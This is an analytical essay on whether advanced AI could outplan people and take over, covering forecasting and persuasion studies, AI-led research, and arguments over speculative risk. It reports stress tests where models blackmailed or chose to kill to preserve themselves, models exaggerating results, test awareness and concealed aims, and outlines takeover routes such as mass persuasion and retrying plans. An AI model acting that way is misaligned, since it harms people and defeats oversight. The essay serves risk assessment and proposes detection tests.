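A closed problem has fixed rules and a checkable answer. AI has recently solved some closed problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves the credit.

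Seven weeks later, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis for decades to argue that many problems are hard. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that a computer had checked the proof and researchers found simpler ones within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said a Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input.

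Even expert forecasters were surprised. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance, earlier in the summer, of solving one of the seven problems this year.

These results refute the old claim that AI can only rearrange what people already know. But mathematics suits AI unusually well. Thousands of agents can fail at a proof without harm, one success is enough, and a computer can confirm it. The equations also stay the same while the agents work on them. By contrast, nobody can verify a plan to seize power beforehand, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and the defenders change what they do.

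Solving some closed problems is useful in a conflict, though. A method of breaking into a computer either works or doesn't, so an agent can practice on its own copy of the software until it succeeds. AI may therefore become superhuman at parts of a plan long before it can make and carry out the whole plan.

### Work without an answer key

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a better test of open-ended work. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animations and architectural designs, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's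 GPT-6 Astra.

This is very fast progress, but the best agent still fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a plan required five projects of this difficulty, all of which had to succeed on the first try. The plan's chance of success would be about 1.2% if each project had a 41.3% chance, up from about one in 100 million at 2.5%. An agent that could retry its failed projects would do much better, as long as nobody tried to stop it. Freelance clients want the work to succeed, but people who discovered an attempted takeover would try to make it fail.

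In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played *Diplomacy* against people in an online league. In this board game, seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This took some negotiation, but the board and rules never changed, and its opponents could not shut it down.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that games give a misleading idea of what superintelligence could do. They think machines are so much better than people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks require. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interest, both of which are important skills for strategy. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at either, and that trained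 people are already close to that limit.

### Forecasting

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly sets a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI systems, or bots. Both teams answer the same questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better.

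| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

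This test is more reliable than most earlier ones. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results up to May, rejected several earlier claims that AI had caught up, because researchers had mostly tested AI on past events. An AI system that searches the web for background on a past event may come across the outcome, which can't happen when the event is still in the future.

AI has also placed near the top in other forecasting contests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. One win could be luck, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social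 and political questions. De Neufville now thinks they are close, but also works with an AI forecasting company.

People dispute the results of ForecastBench, another test, more sharply. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute itself warned about the age of the human forecasts and planned a new round for the fall.

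Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the odds on betting markets. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that come with a market price and found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten the price. An AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. This result gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because we would expect it if the market were already near the limit of what anyone can predict.

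Their prediction about forecasting therefore still holds, but barely. AI has caught up with a trained team but hasn't meaningfully outperformed one. The next few seasons should be a good test. The bots' score should stay close to zero if people are near the limit, and rise well above zero if they aren't.

Strategy also requires a skill that ordinary forecasting doesn't, which is predicting what will happen *if* the planner does one thing rather than another. Someone can be very good at predicting elections without knowing how to win one. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there think it has improved but is still behind the best people. They are now testing it with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building an empire, because they can reload a saved game, change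 one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can do this with real history, so the skill is hard to test and probably hard to train.

### Persuasion

AI has a clearer lead in persuasion, at least in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged text messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who argued for the position. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a neutral chat.

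| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |

Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive, even though it let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Slowing the AI down eliminated the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, so it could supply far more information. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters in few real tasks, since nobody outside an experiment would slow an AI system down to keep the contest fair.

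In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior.

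None of this quite tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interest. They had discounted an earlier experiment in which AI persuaded people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. They have a point, since a person who gives £20 to sick children might still refuse to help an AI system escape. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes closer by extending the tests to finance and health, where acting on bad advice can harm people, but the prediction remains largely untested.

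The results also may not carry over to ordinary life. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, but finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside experiments. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, using a definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and capturing attention. People who join an experiment have agreed to read the messages, whereas most people who receive a long political argument from a stranger can ignore it.

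An AI system trying to gain power would not have to persuade everyone, or anyone in particular. If only one person in 100,000 would agree to do something seriously harmful, the system would find about 100 such people in ten million conversations. No human con artist could hold that many conversations. However, many of the people who refused might tell somebody about it.

### Does ability stop at the human level?

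The AI Futures Project accepts that chance limits how well anyone can forecast or persuade, but sees no reason why that limit should match current human ability. In 1980, someone might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Superforecasters later did better than the pundits, and teams of superforecasters did better still. The group compares Narayanan and Kapoor to someone who sees that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concludes that this must also be the speed of light.

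This is a good reply to the claim that people are already near the limit, but it doesn't show how much higher the limit is. Chess had a lot of room above the best human, while predicting coin tosses has none. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have little room left for improvement.

A small advantage can matter over many contests. A side that wins 55% of the time has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 separate contests. A small advantage is much less useful to an AI system that people would shut down after its first serious defeat.

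Some evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that people will have AI to help them too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Defenders would benefit similarly, but only as long as their own judgment improved on the AI's advice. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, people now do best by following the computer's advice. If the same became true of strategy, defenders would depend entirely on the advice of AI systems, perhaps including copies of the model they were trying to stop.

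### AI that improves AI

Self-improvement is separate from strategic ability, but it could make AI superhuman at strategy before people had time to prepare. Earlier technologies helped to improve themselves to some extent. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. But people still had to invent those improvements, while AI may eventually invent its own.

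Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact number deserves some caution, but such a large rise in six months is hard to dismiss.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found much less ability. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that exaggerated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the problem. In an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the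 engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had studied those questions rejected both results.

These findings are compatible, because much of a company's research is writing code and running experiments that somebody has already thought of. It is more surprising that models that could not match a recent training method belong to the same generation of AI that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. One likely reason is that a computer can check an agent's proof, whereas experiments on training methods are slow and expensive, and their results are often ambiguous.

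The remaining human work also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose the 26% that Claude led would have taken 26% of the time, and Claude did it instantly. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go only about 35% faster. If AI took over 90%, research could go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times as fast. Even if AI's share of the work rises steadily, most of the acceleration will come as that share approaches 100%.

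## Can features expected only of future systems support the claim?

No existing AI system can plan better than a government, and people still do most AI research. Much of the case for ruin therefore relies on posited features, which people expect of future systems but have not observed in existing ones. Critics object that any technology can be made to look ruinous by imagining a worse version of it. In 1889, for example, an opponent of electricity could have imagined a current that jumped from city to city without wires.

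In *AI Risk Again*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson found it odd that impressive new chatbots had set off fears of extinction, because they were so unlike the "self-improving very-broadly-able full-agents with hidden intentions" that people feared.

### Mere possibilities

Philosophers discussed the same problem in the 2000s, in debates about nanotechnology. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls an argument from what might happen a "mere possibility argument" and points out that anyone can invent as many as they like. For example, almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in war. Yet some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and is about to fire it at their own head for fun, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop.

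Hansson proposes two tests. The first is whether the technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. The second is whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the technology. The fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor fails the second test, because any useful invention might do that. The fear that machines will outplan people passes it, because technologies such as vaccines can't plan. But this fear has trouble with the first test, because AI might also prevent a disaster that would otherwise cause ruin. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence that one is more likely than the other.

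In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to arguments that move from a possible invention to a problem that needs attention now, as if the invention were certain. His examples include immortality and machines with so much agency that criminal law must hold them responsible. Nineteen years later, immortality has not been achieved, but AI agents do act on their own. Nordmann's objection was reasonable, but it gave no way to tell which of these possibilities would come true.

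Nordmann is less critical of the forecast that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. That forecast led people to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it, and present evidence can help answer both questions. A feature expected only of future AI systems can support a claim about danger in the same way, if it raises questions that people can investigate now.

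### Speculative risks

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research might settle it. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course already determined whether it would hit, and better measurements settled the question. By contrast, further observation probably won't settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade, because that depends on events that haven't happened yet. Their speculative risks include catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions.

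Whether a risk comes from luck or from ignorance matters when people take it repeatedly. A yearly risk of war adds up, while uncertainty about one asteroid's course does not. The difference matters much less for a single decision, where a 2% chance of death is equally bad either way.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to start by reducing uncertainty about speculative risks, for example by paying for research on how attackers actually use AI and by requiring companies to report failures. They oppose restrictions that make sense only if those risks are real, such as licenses for building powerful models. Investigating first worked well with the asteroid 2024 YR4 because astronomers had seven years before the possible impact.

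The AI Futures Project replies that the two kinds of risk differ only in degree. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Knowing more facts, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon, could settle much of that disagreement. Knowing whether future AI systems will behave like agents might similarly help with the disagreement about AI, though the group concedes that the AI case is harder.

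It also argues that early warnings about COVID would have counted as speculative. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right, although they had to assume that the virus would spread as easily outside China. But they had more evidence than those who warn about AI, because the virus already existed and had killed about 3,000 people, and there had been earlier pandemics.

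### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen had leaned toward the growthers on COVID, but he took a different view of AI. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he recommended "radical agnosticism". He argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He added that people who argue about the future for long tend to become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that goes on working.

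Scott Alexander responded with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, nobody could predict what would happen, but few people would stop worrying. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want doesn't mean each has a 1% chance, because the length of the list depends on how finely its author divides the possibilities.

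Past cases don't settle the matter either. Someone could argue that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity. Alexander answers that, about a dozen times in human evolution, a more intelligent species arose from an older one and wiped it out. The first set of cases suggests a risk of about 0%, and the second suggests about 100%.

Alexander is right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger either. If total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%, as Alexander says, then any new invention we know nothing about has an even chance of causing ruin. Laplace's rule gives the same absurd result when there are no cases. Alexander's own estimate of 33% comes from thinking about AI in particular.

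Cowen also had an argument that doesn't commit the fallacy. Cowen thought the calm of recent decades was ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve it, and that AI could help with other threats to human existence. (Cowen supported alignment research and had funded some of it.) Cowen was right to compare the risks of adopting AI with those of refusing it. But that comparison requires at least a rough estimate of each risk, and someone radically agnostic about AI has no good reason to expect it to reduce the other dangers.

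The available estimates are rough. Yoshua Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he says such numbers deserve some trust, much like economists' long-term forecasts, but shouldn't decide policy on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor trust these estimates less because they are personal judgments that often differ by factors of ten or more.

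### Three imagined dangers

Some imagined dangers do become real. Atmospheric ignition, grey goo and the fission bomb all began as ideas about things nobody had built. LA-602 and later calculations ruled out atmospheric ignition, and nobody has built grey goo. But Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the United States exploded a bomb that used one in 1945.

People could have looked for three signs in advance: a known mechanism, a partial demonstration, and somebody paying to have the thing built.

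| Danger | Mechanism | Partial demonstration | Paid builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942 | Nitrogen can fuse, but the heat escapes too fast | None | None |
| Grey goo, 1986 | Bacteria copy themselves, but nobody had a workable design for a machine that could | None | Almost none |
| Fission bomb, 1933 | A chain reaction, but in no known element | None | None |
| Fission bomb, end of 1942 | A chain reaction in uranium | A working reactor | A large government program |

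In 1933 the fission bomb looked no more likely than grey goo did in 1986. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei split, and within months physicists found that each split released enough neutrons to cause more. Anyone who had dismissed the bomb in 1933 therefore needed to reconsider by 1939. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago. It produced only about half a watt, but physicists understood how to get from there to a bomb.

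A known mechanism, funded research and promising experiments don't guarantee that a technology will arrive. Fusion is known to power the sun, and governments have paid for research and promising experiments on it since the 1950s, yet no power station runs on it.

Advanced AI has been partly demonstrated, and people are paid very well to build it, so it resembles the atomic bomb in 1942 more than grey goo, the hypothetical swarm of self-replicating nanomachines. The case for AI is weakest on how the feared capabilities would arise. Physicists could count neutrons to predict when a chain reaction would sustain itself, but nobody can calculate how much training would make a model plan better than a government.

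Customers also want only some of the feared features. They want agents that plan well and work alone, so companies can't leave those abilities out the way engineers could leave free-living replicators out of nanotechnology. But hardly anybody wants to buy an agent that hides its aims, so that feature would have to arise as an unwanted result of training.

### What stress tests show

In a stress test, researchers put a model under unusual pressure to see whether it will misbehave. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, cite a scenario invented by Anthropic in which several models chose to kill a person to save themselves. They also cite blackmail by Claude Opus 4. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that such harmful behavior is rare. The three run a company that aims to automate work, so they have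 an interest in the outcome, but their reply is fair.

To estimate how often an AI model will misbehave in use, we need to know how often real tasks resemble the scenarios in which it misbehaved during testing. Engineers similarly need to know a bridge's traffic, as well as how much its beams can carry, to estimate how often it will fail. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 90% of runs of a contrived scenario, and one real task in ten million resembles that scenario. Ordinary users would almost never see blackmail, but if people gave such agents a billion tasks a day, it would happen about 90 times daily.

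Barnett and colleagues also doubt that we can learn much about superintelligent AI from bad behavior provoked by hostile inputs, because they see no reason to expect such systems to face inputs chosen to provoke them. This seems too optimistic, since criminals and spies already look for inputs that make AI misbehave.

A stress test can disprove the claim that a model would never do something, but it is much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because the researchers may not have tried the right kind of pressure. Models may also recognize the test. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported that signs of situational awareness had jumped in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He found this unsettling. A model that suspects a test might behave unusually well, or it might misbehave because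 the scenario seems to call for a villain, so the results could make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

Fermi's reactor was also contrived, but it was strong evidence because a well-tested theory connected it to the bomb. No such theory connects a model's blackmail in an invented office to a takeover. The stress tests show that models will sometimes choose harmful means, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a model could succeed in taking over.

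### The problem of waiting

For some dangerous features, the first full observation might be the disaster, so people who wait to see them in full may wait too long. Yudkowsky and Soares, as Barnett and colleagues quote them, divide the future into a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and an "after", when it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Engineers can test their methods only in the "before" period, but the methods must work the first time in the "after" period.

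Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. Microsoft, for example, is too strong for anyone to switch off like a tool but too weak to take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people can find faults and correct them, as developers have done with language models since GPT-1.

A gradual rise in capability helps less with systems that behave well only until they are strong enough to win, but some would probably misjudge their strength and give themselves away by acting too soon. If 1,000 such systems each had a 1% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would do so would be more than 99.99%. This assumes that the systems err independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

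A run of safe models can also mislead people about the next one. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes Alexander's example, in which models trained with 10²³ calculations were supposed to be dangerous and weren't, and the same happened at 10²⁴. People could easily conclude from these failed warnings that the next size up will be safe too.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes dangerous, and a 50% chance that it becomes dangerous at one of the next ten generations, each equally likely. After *n* safe generations, the chance that the next one is dangerous is

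0.05 / (1 − 0.05*n*)

| Safe generations so far | Chance that any of the rest is dangerous | Chance that the next one is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

Each safe generation is good news overall, but the next step becomes riskier. Laplace's rule implies that the next step becomes less risky, because it assumes that every case carries the same risk. Waiting also leaves less time to prepare, and Bengio points out that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place.

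### What would count against the claim

Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning makes the claim "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning no observation before the disaster could count against it. If a model behaves badly, that confirms the fear, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies plans to poison the office. The suspicion could be true, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

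The objection is sound against anyone who treats warning signs as evidence of danger but doesn't treat their absence as evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a type of AI is dangerous. They expect tests to reveal a warning sign 60% of the time if it is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, a warning sign should raise their estimate to 60%, and its absence should lower it to 10%. A sign can raise the estimate only if its absence would lower it.

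Barnett and colleagues' argument has a similar problem. They say that blackmail and killing for self-preservation fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. But people are capable of almost anything, from charity to murder, so that theory would also fit nearly any result.

Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, and language models have become much easier to control. Both facts should lower the estimated risk of ruin somewhat. But they provide little evidence about a system that would hide its aims until it was strong, so better evidence would have to come from tests that are hard to fake.

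In one such test, a blind audit, one team would secretly train a hidden aim into some models, and another team would try to identify them by examining their internal workings. If auditors kept succeeding as models grew more capable, and then found no hidden aims in ordinary models, there would be much less reason to fear concealed aims. Developers could also leave passwords or spare computing power within reach of agents that don't need them for their work. It would be reassuring if more capable agents took them less often, provided the agents couldn't tell they were being tested.

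Superhuman strategy would look less likely if AI forecasters only stayed level with human teams for several more years. Rapid self-improvement would also look less likely if AI took over a growing share of AI research without speeding it up much. Someone who would not lower their estimate of the danger even after all of these results should not raise it after the next case of blackmail by an AI system.
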